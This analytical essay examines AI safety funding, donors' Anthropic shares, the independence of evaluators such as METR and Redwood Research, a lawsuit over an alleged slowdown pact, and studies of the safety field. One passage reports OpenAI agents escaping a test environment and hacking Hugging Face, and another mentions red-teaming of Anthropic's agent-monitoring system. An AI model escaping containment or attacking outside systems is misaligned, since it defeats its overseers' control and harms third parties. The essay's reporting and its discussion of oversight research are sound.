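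Executives can still benefit from a fear they sincerely hold. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times, noted that both companies were warning of danger while preparing to sell shares and hoping to influence regulation. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the discussion had again moved to existential risk and away from AI systems that armies already use to kill people. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which is harder to explain as publicity if the pause was costly.

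### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic listed on the stock market, a group of academics, executives and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to court investors and employees. They concluded that it was "not a safe AI company". At least 80 prominent people had signed at launch, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Others could add their names through a web form, and within a week there were more than 1,000 names.

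Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in their newsletter that the Center for AI Safety had led the campaign (*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, 2026). In its press release on the day, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the centre said only that it had "joined" a coalition. Hendrycks has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin was among the first signers. Readers of the press release might have wanted to know who organised the statement, though neither connection to xAI makes the criticism wrong.

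Several signers had been close to Anthropic's founders or their backers. Max Tegmark had founded the Future of Life Institute with Jaan Tallinn, Anthropic's first lead investor. Tallinn had also discussed that investment with Nate Soares of MIRI. Geoffrey Irving wrote an influential 2018 paper on AI safety with Amodei and Paul Christiano when all three were at OpenAI. These ties didn't stop the signers from publicly attacking Anthropic when it would hurt most.

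Most of the famous signers, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker and the economist Oliver Hart, were never part of this circle. The signers also disagreed about AI. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, among the notable signers. Verdon wants AI to advance as fast as possible, while Soares thinks developers should stop.

The signers accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". This wording helped them sign together because it can mean two opposite things and doesn't commit them to either. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the Center for AI Safety alleges Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. Sacks and other opponents of regulation think Anthropic wants rules so strict that its competitors can't follow them. The company could have done some of each on different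 bills.

The signers also cited Anthropic's weakened safety pledges, which was fair, since that February the company had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Tegmark was less fair when he added that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI in public but boasted "in private" to investors that it was a competitive advantage. Anthropic made that point in its public stock market filing, where it described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next.

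Anthropic didn't immediately respond to the statement. A month earlier, Amodei had answered similar complaints from Nathan Calvin, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei listed sacrifices the company had made, including delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies and supporting a California transparency law. Mowshowitz accepted that the sacrifices were real but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. Calvin's own list included a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", which is hard to reconcile with the second-best strategy that Gwern Branwen remembered Amodei describing in 2022.

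### An agreement to slow down?

Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it the same day. The call also led to a lawsuit. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States, and they argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, leaving subscribers with less for their money.

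American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, but it lets companies independently make the same choice. The plaintiffs have to show that the four leaders made an agreement and weren't just expressing the same opinion. They allege that the coordination began months before the essay (Eastman, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*, 2026). OpenAI's representatives later told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development (Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). Those conversations may matter more in court than the public posts, though discussing a pause doesn't by itself establish an agreement.

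If there was an agreement, good intentions may not excuse it. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' argument that competitors can't "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court took a similar position in 1978, when it rejected a professional society's claim that price competition between engineers would endanger the public. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies govern its safety. That argument fits poorly with the complaint of his clients, who are customers, that progress will be too slow.

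The companies didn't immediately comment on the suit. In his essay, Amodei had acknowledged the legal problem and asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said companies needn't wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking for an exemption. Hawley does object, and told a Senate hearing there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law.

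## Fortunes made in AI companies as a source of safety funding

Some of the people who got rich from AI companies now fund research into whether those companies' products are safe. A founder or early investor whose shares in a developer have risen may donate some of them to a charity, which funds a nonprofit that studies or tests AI models. The nonprofit's findings can then affect how much customers, regulators and investors trust the developer, and so what its shares are worth.

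On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for outside evaluators such as METR to work inside every leading AI company, the Substack writer Kevin Bass published a long attack on this loop. Bass (2026) argued that METR's funders depend on the value of Anthropic's shares, that METR therefore can't risk damaging the company, and that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". The post drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which didn't check the post's claims. METR says it has never accepted money from an AI company, so the payroll claim is wrong, but the argument about its funders is harder to dismiss.

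### Who pays for AI safety research

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It made 226 public grants in the field in 2025, worth about $400 million, and may give about $1 billion in 2026. The table compares it with the other main philanthropic funders and leaves out governments and the companies' own safety teams. Most of the amounts are estimates based on public statements, and the 2026 figures are forecasts from the summer.

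| Funder | Main source of its money | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Shares in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | 35 | 30 |
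| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 20 |
| Four smaller funds | Various donors | 19 | 23 |
| Total | | 554 | 1,793 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply 56% in 2026. Two of the smaller funds have no firm figure for 2025, and leaving them out would raise that year's share to 74%. The totals count some money twice because a few of these funders give to one another. The forecast for Longview is double the amount it moved in the first half of the year, so a few large early gifts could have inflated the forecast.

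Coefficient Giving agrees that the field relies on it too heavily. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that other donors could "correct our blind spots" and that Coefficient Giving had been slow to put more money into technical research. Many of its top grantees want less than half of their income to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can allow them to accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving also estimated that outside donors who took its advice could do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' next grant would. It was trying to recruit donors at the time, so that estimate may be too high.

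Moskovitz, Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, were four of the five main backers of Anthropic's first funding round. The four funders linked to them supplied about 86% of the 2025 total, but very little of that money is likely to have come from Anthropic shares. Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune paid for nearly all of the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Anthropic shares will matter more for future grants, as the company's investors and staff become able to sell them.

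### How much Anthropic stock does Good Ventures hold?

Tuna told Forbes that she and Moskovitz had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, both to direct any large return to philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Nobody outside the foundation can give an exact figure, but the magazine put the stake at about $500 million in mid-November 2025. It also reported that neither the couple nor their foundation owned any of OpenAI (Forbes India's *Change agents*). Moskovitz has since written that the shares are "entirely in our foundation", which most naturally means Good Ventures. KSL reported that a spokesperson told The New York Times only that the shares had gone to an undisclosed nonprofit.

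The tax filings leave the question open. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* shows assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024, before the transfer. A later filing puts them at $10.1 billion. Protos found that this filing names hundreds of public stocks but groups private investments into general categories, and that Anthropic doesn't appear by name.

Bass's figure of $7.7 billion seems to be based on an upper limit. Forbes later reported that the couple had donated at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. That limit is hard to reconcile with Forbes's earlier estimate of $500 million. A $500 million stake would be 0.8% of a company worth $62.5 billion, but investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion only three months after that estimate. Either the estimate was far too low, or the couple donated well under 0.8%.

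At the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, the maximum stake of 0.8% would be worth $12 billion. If the stake was really worth $500 million in November 2025, it would have grown to at least about $2 billion, ignoring dilution by new shares, so the plausible range is very wide. Bass also claimed that the shares made up most of the foundation's portfolio. Assuming the other assets were worth $10.1 billion, even a 0.8% stake would have been only about 43% of the portfolio in September. At the listing price it would be 54%, so the claim could have become true since, but only if the stake is close to the maximum.

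The couple can no longer profit personally from the shares they gave away, but Good Ventures still has an interest in Anthropic's success, because a higher share price gives the foundation more to spend on the causes its founders care about. For people who plan to give away nearly everything they own, that may be a stronger motive than getting richer.

### What Anthropic's founders have promised

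Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In February 2026, when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion, Forbes estimated that each of them owned about 1.8% of the company. On those figures, each pledge was worth about $5.47 billion, and all seven together were worth about $38.3 billion. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* gave a total of $37.8 billion because it rounded each pledge down to $5.4 billion before multiplying by seven.

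The same calculation at $1.5 trillion gives $21.6 billion each and $151 billion altogether. But KSL put the pledge at $112 billion, based on the listing price, which would mean each founder owns about 1.33%. Anthropic issued new shares between February and November, which reduced everyone's percentage. But the number of shares would have had to grow by 35% in those nine months to explain the whole gap, so Forbes's estimate was probably also too high.

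The pledge's value also depends on the date used. Anthropic's value rose above $2 trillion on its first day of trading, and at that price the smaller holdings would make the pledge worth $149 billion. Another circulating figure, $37 billion, looks like the February total but refers to possible annual giving. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would together have $370 billion for philanthropy, and they would give $37 billion a year if they spent a tenth of it annually.

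These totals are not forecasts of AI safety funding, because the founders promised the money to charity in general and there is no sign that the promise is legally binding. Some of the money will probably go to global health and other causes. Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan were already discussing which charities do the most good when they were doctoral students, and at least one founder plans to donate to a US government savings programme for children.

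Anthropic's 5,300 employees may matter as much as its founders. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of them take part in a programme that matches their donations, and that the company could donate three shares for each one that early hires gave. Many can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* (Sultan and Shah) reports that pledges and a new company fund together commit about 20% of Anthropic's shares to public purposes. The company fund accounts for 5% and the founders for about 7.5%. The remaining 7.5% presumably comes from employees' pledges and the matching programme.

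Anthropic's scaling policy recommends outside reviews by bodies with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest rewrite, has noted that many Anthropic employees belong socially to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do those reviews. A reviewer could therefore meet the policy's requirement by owning no shares while still relying on donations from people with large shareholdings in Anthropic.

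### Two charities tied to the companies

Anthropic announced a company fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, on 18 October 2026. The fund's 5% of the shares would be worth $75 billion at the listing valuation. Anthropic's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline it hasn't yet disclosed. The plan needs stockholders' approval. Anthropic will own the fund outright and has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political donations, but hasn't explained who will choose the grants.

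The fund may do little for outside evaluators. Anthropic says its own AI safety and interpretability research will stay inside the company, and the fund is meant for other kinds of giving, such as help for workers whose jobs AI affects. If the fund did pay evaluators, they would be taking money from a company that Anthropic owns, which METR's current rules would presumably forbid.

The OpenAI Foundation is already making grants. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, and appoints the company's board. All but one of the foundation's directors also sit on that board, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Because the foundation is legally a public charity, it is exempt from the rule that private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be about $6.5 billion for a fund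 of this size. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, perhaps a quarter of it on AI safety. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads its work on "AI resilience", which includes testing the safety of models.

Critics want OpenAI's foundation to have its own board. When California let nonprofit health insurers become businesses in the 1990s, the insurers' charitable assets went to new foundations that the companies didn't govern. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, defends the link between company and charity by arguing that the foundation will have more to give if OpenAI succeeds. That is true, but the link also makes the directors who judge whether a product is too dangerous to sell responsible for a charity that gains from selling it.

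So far, the evidence on whether the foundation's money silences critics is mixed. PICO California, a network of community groups, belongs to a coalition that campaigns for tighter control of the foundation. It accepted a $450,000 grant from the foundation, with no unusual restrictions on advocacy, and says it will stay in the coalition. But during the lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, demanding their private communications about organising and funding. Some of them took this as intimidation.

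### How funders choose grants

Coefficient Giving usually looks for grantees itself instead of waiting for applications. In late 2025 three people on its technical safety team investigated grants, and they handled more than $140 million that year, up from $40 million in 2024. One employee has guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Because the group is so small, a line of work that they all overlook can go unfunded.

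The most detailed criticism comes from a former head of an AI policy advocacy group who had helped run public grant competitions for homelessness services for five years. The critic looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic and two other funders, and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. Nearly all the experienced grantmakers had learned the job inside effective altruism. They also tended to be researchers, which might help explain why the field funds about three governance researchers for every advocate.

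In the homelessness competitions, applicants knew in advance how many points each result would earn, such as up to eight for providing as many apartments as they had promised. Independent judges scored the applications, and everyone could see the scores. The critic argued that AI safety funders use no formal criteria for most governance grants, so applicants can't tell what the funders want, and reviewers can favour people and projects they like. The critic sent the five funders a draft of these complaints. Some sent corrections, but the critic said none affected the main point.

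The critic had a stake in this, having run a group that relied on such donors and wanted more money to go to advocacy. Scoring also works best when somebody can count the results, such as the apartments a charity has provided. Nobody can count the disasters that a policy paper prevented, and points for citations or meetings with officials might reward the wrong work. The proposal allowed for this by letting a funder overrule the score with a written reason. Writing one would be a small burden, and it would show when a reviewer had departed from the funder's stated priorities.

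Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* deals with personal bias more directly. It keeps the private declarations, independent reviews and recusals that Open Philanthropy used. Anyone who investigates grants must update a list of their close relationships and financial interests at least once a year. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and Coefficient Giving discourages them from joining grantees' boards.

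The policy defines a conflict of interest as a conflict between an individual's private interests and official duties. Good Ventures' Anthropic shares don't fit that definition, since they belong to an institution and no member of staff profits from them. An employee whose spouse works at Anthropic might have to step aside from a grant to an evaluator of Anthropic, but recusal can't solve the problem of the shares, because Good Ventures would still own them whoever took over the grant.

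Some applicants think the shares already influence decisions. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to stop companies developing more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Nobody has produced evidence of that, and there are other explanations. The law restricts what a private foundation can spend on lobbying, and Good Ventures has also avoided groups whose views have no obvious bearing on Anthropic's profits, including some conservative think tanks. Tallinn's grant priorities also count against the theory. He led Anthropic's first funding round, yet those priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could cost Anthropic money.

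### METR and Redwood Research

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The supporters it names include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, people from the trading firm Jane Street, Schmidt Sciences, Longview's pooled funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It also has money from the British government's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office.

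METR's list of funders includes neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures. The list is incomplete, and Longview's pooled money could come from almost anyone, but Bass's account of money passing from Moskovitz's shares to METR has an undocumented step. The connection is easier to make for Tallinn and Schmidt, who both backed Anthropic in 2021 and are behind funders that METR names. METR's income is still more varied than Bass suggested, and METR would probably survive losing any one of these donors.

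METR takes no money from AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* states that it also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers and gifts made at their direction. This rule blocks the route that worried Karnofsky, at a time when doing so could lose METR a lot of money. It seems to be stricter than METR's earlier practice. In *elizabethbarnes s quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, appears to have described accepting some donations from the companies' staff, though not from senior decision-makers, and for less than half of METR's funding.

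AI companies give METR free use of their models. This saves METR money, but the access matters more than the savings because METR can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and internal tools, and kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)).

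Redwood Research studies "AI control", safeguards that should still work if a model tries to get round them. Coefficient Giving helped it get started and awarded it $36,566,000 in November 2025, about 9% of the funder's AI safety giving that year. Redwood doesn't appear to have published a donor rule like METR's.

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Greenblatt now appears on METR's staff list. People with these skills are scarce, and they understandably move between the few organisations that want them. But when Redwood and METR agree about an incident, their agreement is less independent than that of two unconnected organisations.

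### Can they afford to criticise?

METR has published criticism of Anthropic. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The Chinese version of METR's publications list, *动态*, dates that report to March 2026 and also includes reviews of three of Anthropic's risk reports. An evaluator that couldn't risk embarrassing Anthropic would have been unlikely to publish the vulnerabilities. However, Anthropic had agreed to the exercise, and one can't tell from the record what METR would do with a finding that threatened a major product.

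Bass's theory is difficult to test because almost any result would fit it. On Bass's view, a reassuring report helps sell Claude, while a frightening one makes Claude look powerful and attracts donations to safety groups. Bass applies the same reasoning to the Tarbell Center, the journalism charity that publishes Transformer, but Transformer's report on Anthropic's political donation embarrassed the company.

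In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes a better case that depends less on money, arguing that METR has too few staff to supervise Anthropic and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

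The comparison with accountants is fair on personal ties, but METR has the advantage on payment because it doesn't charge the companies it assesses, whereas companies pay their own auditors. However, METR lacks the laws and professional bodies that support auditors.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, offers a different defence: nobody else would have funded the work. He told Semafor that work like Redwood's "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", because governments move too slowly and have struggled to keep staff at their own AI safety institutes, while companies shouldn't regulate themselves (Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He also said that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". His defence is convincing for Redwood's early years, when hardly any other funder was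 interested. It is less convincing for 2026, because METR has raised tens of millions of dollars while refusing money from the companies and their employees.

Relying on AI fortunes carries a risk even if no donor interferes. TNW argues that if AI shares fell, the budget for outside scrutiny would shrink just when scrutiny was most needed. A crash might not make scrutiny more urgent, because developers would also have less to spend on new models, but the budget could certainly shrink. Nonprofits that had counted on Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund lost their promised grants when FTX collapsed in 2022. A foundation can reduce this risk by selling its AI shares and buying other assets, which would also weaken its interest in the companies' success. Critics of the OpenAI Foundation are already asking it to diversify.

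The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has its own standard for independence, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and starts an evaluator with money from their father's charity. The father has invested in the company, and the sister offers her brother a well-paid job while he is testing its product.

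No known case is that blatant, but the gap on donors' stakes matters for Anthropic, where the largest potential conflicts now involve donors' shares. Publishing more about donations would at least let readers judge these conflicts. METR names many of its donors but not how much each gave. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and also gets much of its money from Coefficient Giving, lists the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 (Epoch AI's *Funders*).

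## What studies of the whole field show

The relationships in the earlier cases are unusually well documented, often because somebody sued or chose to disclose them, so they may not be typical. Other researchers have studied the field as a whole by describing its community, mapping who writes papers with whom, counting what companies publish and asking researchers what holds them back. Few set out to measure the effect of a friendship or a grant, but their results suggest other explanations for much of the field's agenda.

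### How people join the AI safety community

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed kept meeting at AI events a tightly knit group of people who worried about superintelligence. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund began giving such people large sums, and Ahmed wanted to know how the money would affect the group (Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). She and colleagues at Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) studied four of the group's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

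*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another and hold together a single "epistemic community", which they define by its "shared values and methods of knowledge production". This definition is looser than Haas's because it doesn't require recognised expertise, so it fits the early safety researchers better.

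Some people joined without sharing effective altruism's beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that computer science professors used Future Fund money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching, and treated it as an ordinary grant without asking about the "ideological project" behind it. Others said they disagreed with some of the movement's ideas but liked the community. Ahmed was recalling this in an interview, and did not say how many professors took the money or whether it changed their later work.

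Ahmed had asked the co-authors why their study would matter if the community dissolved within a year. FTX did collapse, but the community kept growing, so it evidently didn't depend on Bankman-Fried. However, it still had Open Philanthropy, a much older funder, and ChatGPT came out the same month FTX collapsed.

Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left the AI ethics community out of their analysis. Without a comparison, it's hard to say whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields, many of which also have their own forums, prizes and career advice. The article appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors said that earlier reviewers had found some of the issue's papers too negative or too general about the people they described, which the editors saw as pressure not to write about power. They may be right,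 but having contributors review each other could draw the same complaint that critics make about AI safety, that its research circulates mainly among sympathetic readers.

Another contributor, Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement before becoming a critic, went much further, telling Hendrix that without transhumanism, effective altruism and related ideologies, "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now". DeepMind's history partly supports this, since its founders and first investor already believed AGI was coming. But "almost certainly" is too strong, because better chips and neural networks would probably have led somebody to try building general systems, perhaps later and under another name.

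Campos and Schiff trace the early community's influence through its vocabulary. MIRI and Bostrom's institute in Oxford emphasised concepts such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (an AI's willingness to let people correct it). Safety researchers still use these concepts, though they have adapted some of the older ideas to language models. This is good evidence that ideas spread from a small group to a large field, but it doesn't show whether researchers would have studied the same problems under different names.

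Campos and Schiff also describe a change of leadership in 2015 and 2016, when influence moved from MIRI to people such as Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, who expected AI to improve more gradually and thought the technical problems easier to solve. They link the change to new money, but wrongly report that Elon Musk gave OpenAI $1 billion. That was the total its donors pledged, and Musk gave $38 million. Even $38 million was far more than MIRI had ever received, so the error exaggerates the change but doesn't disprove it. Their chapter is more reliable on the community's ideas than on funding and ownership.

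### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the safety and ethics communities are. They used keyword lists and then a language model to find 6,442 papers about safety or ethics among 102,329 from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They scored each paper by the share of its safety and ethics keywords that were safety keywords, from 0 for only ethics to 1 for only safety. They scored authors in a similar way, and linked any two who had written a paper together. They kept only the 4,564 of 20,690 authors who had more than one paper, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse.

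Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same group. Suppose three researchers work mainly on safety and three mainly on ethics, and two people are linked if they have written together. If there are three links between safety researchers, two between ethics researchers and one across the groups, then five of the six links are within a group, and homophily is 83%. To judge whether that is high, one can compare it with the result of shuffling the group labels at random, which would average 40% because 6 of the 15 possible pairs are within a group.

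In the real network, homophily, the share of co-author links that joined two researchers from the same group, was 83.1%. It was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, which implies that about 47 of every 100 links joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 crossed between the groups. The overall figure is higher than either group's because each crossing link is counted in both groups' figures but only once in the total. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to subject, overall homophily would have been around 50%, since the groups are similar in size.

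Roytburg and Miller take this to mean that more than four-fifths of collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on one side, which can't be right, because co-authors share at least one paper. If one of them has written only about safety, the other has written about safety at least once and can't be exclusively an ethics researcher. If every author were exclusively on one side, no links would cross between the two. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have counted at least some authors who write about both subjects on the side they lean towards. By their own count, 51% of the authors in the network write about both, which makes the divide look much less absolute.

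The labels also raise the score. A joint safety paper moves both co-authors' labels towards safety, so co-authors tend to match even if they met by accident. Shuffling the labels removes this effect, so some of the difference between the real and shuffled networks comes from the method.

Roytburg and Miller then looked at how many people connect the two groups. In the six-researcher example, every chain of co-authors from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher passes through the same two people. In the real network, the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58% of the shortest chains between the groups. But almost any co-authorship network has a few very prolific members, so the table also shows results with the labels shuffled and with the links rewired at random while keeping each author's number of co-authors.

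| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains between groups that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The same for the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The same for the top 5%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected by five steps or fewer | 16.9% | 21.5% | Not given |

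The real figures for the top authors are only a little above those with shuffled labels. A small number of people connect safety and ethics, mostly because a small number of people connect the whole network. Roytburg and Miller call the links extremely fragile because the top 1%'s share of the chains falls to zero when the 100 best-connected authors are removed, but it also falls to zero in both comparison networks. The last row is better evidence of a real gap. It shows that safety and ethics researchers are about a fifth less likely to be within five steps of each other than if the labels were random.

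The study has no data on money or friendship, and other things could have kept the groups apart. Many ethics researchers think that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI already harms. Engineers complain that a call for justice is hard to turn into a change in how a model is trained. Academics also long dismissed safety research, which gave safety researchers a reason to work with one another. If the groups disagreed about what matters, the network would look much the same as if a funder had supported only one side.

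The network also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where a lot of safety work first appears. It pools six years of papers, during which annual output grew from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, so it can't show whether the groups moved apart as safety funding increased. Roytburg and Miller have put their data online, so anyone could repeat the analysis year by year.

### What the companies publish

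In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server for papers published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by topic.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better ways of training models with human feedback | 31 |
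| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous skills | 2 |
| "Model organisms", built to misbehave so that researchers can study them | 1 |
| Safe interaction between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

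Delaney and colleagues then considered three reasons a company might work on each topic: its reputation, regulation, and making its products more useful. The third reason applies strongly to human feedback. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so even a company with no interest in safety would have reason to study it. Informal networks are therefore not needed to explain why it is at the top of the table.

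Interpretability is harder to explain by commerce alone, though several governments were considering rules that would require AI to explain its decisions. Nearly a quarter of the papers were about interpretability, and Dan Hendrycks has blamed its popularity on the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and their associates. But Delaney and colleagues left the values of leaders and employees out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how a general concern about risk would affect the choice between topics. Their study therefore can't test Hendrycks's explanation against a commercial one.

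The zero in the last row means that the companies published nothing Delaney and colleagues put in this category. For those years, that supports Alexander Berger's claim that work like Redwood Research's wouldn't exist without philanthropy. However, Delaney and colleagues expected only three of the neglected topics to stay unattractive to companies (model organisms, safe interaction and safety by design), and control wasn't one of them. If that forecast was right, philanthropy may have brought research on control forward by a few years instead of making it possible.

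The count leaves out safety research that companies keep secret. It would also have missed some joint work led by outsiders, because Delaney and colleagues included a paper only if it was on a company's website or its first author worked there. In September 2024 they corrected an earlier version, which had left out relevant papers because of a fault in their code.

### What researchers say holds them back

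A field's priorities also show in the work that people would like to do but don't. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked why so few studies of AI safety and ethics involve human participants, even though the harms are mostly to people. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through a conference for both the safety and ethics communities.

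Researchers in every discipline were doing less research with human participants than they thought would be useful. They rated obstacles from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a large effect). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, and worries about careers and publication about 1. One interviewee designed a $300,000 study but abandoned it after losing a major grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. If those figures are anywhere near typical, researchers will often run a cheap computer experiment even when everyone involved would prefer a study with human participants.

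Some interviewees described personal influence, mostly from supervisors. One student's mentors opposed working with human subjects. Another student, whose supervisor cared about benchmarks and AGI, planned to slip social questions into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. The supervisors' friends and funders may have had no influence on these views. But one governance researcher complained that at the conference "the safety groups have money and presence". An interviewee who helps review grants had seen funders become more open to social research.

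The people who agreed to be interviewed were probably more interested in human research than most, and 91% of those surveyed lived in North America or Europe. The survey also records only what researchers believe is stopping them from running human studies, and someone who dislikes running them may find it easier to blame a lack of time.

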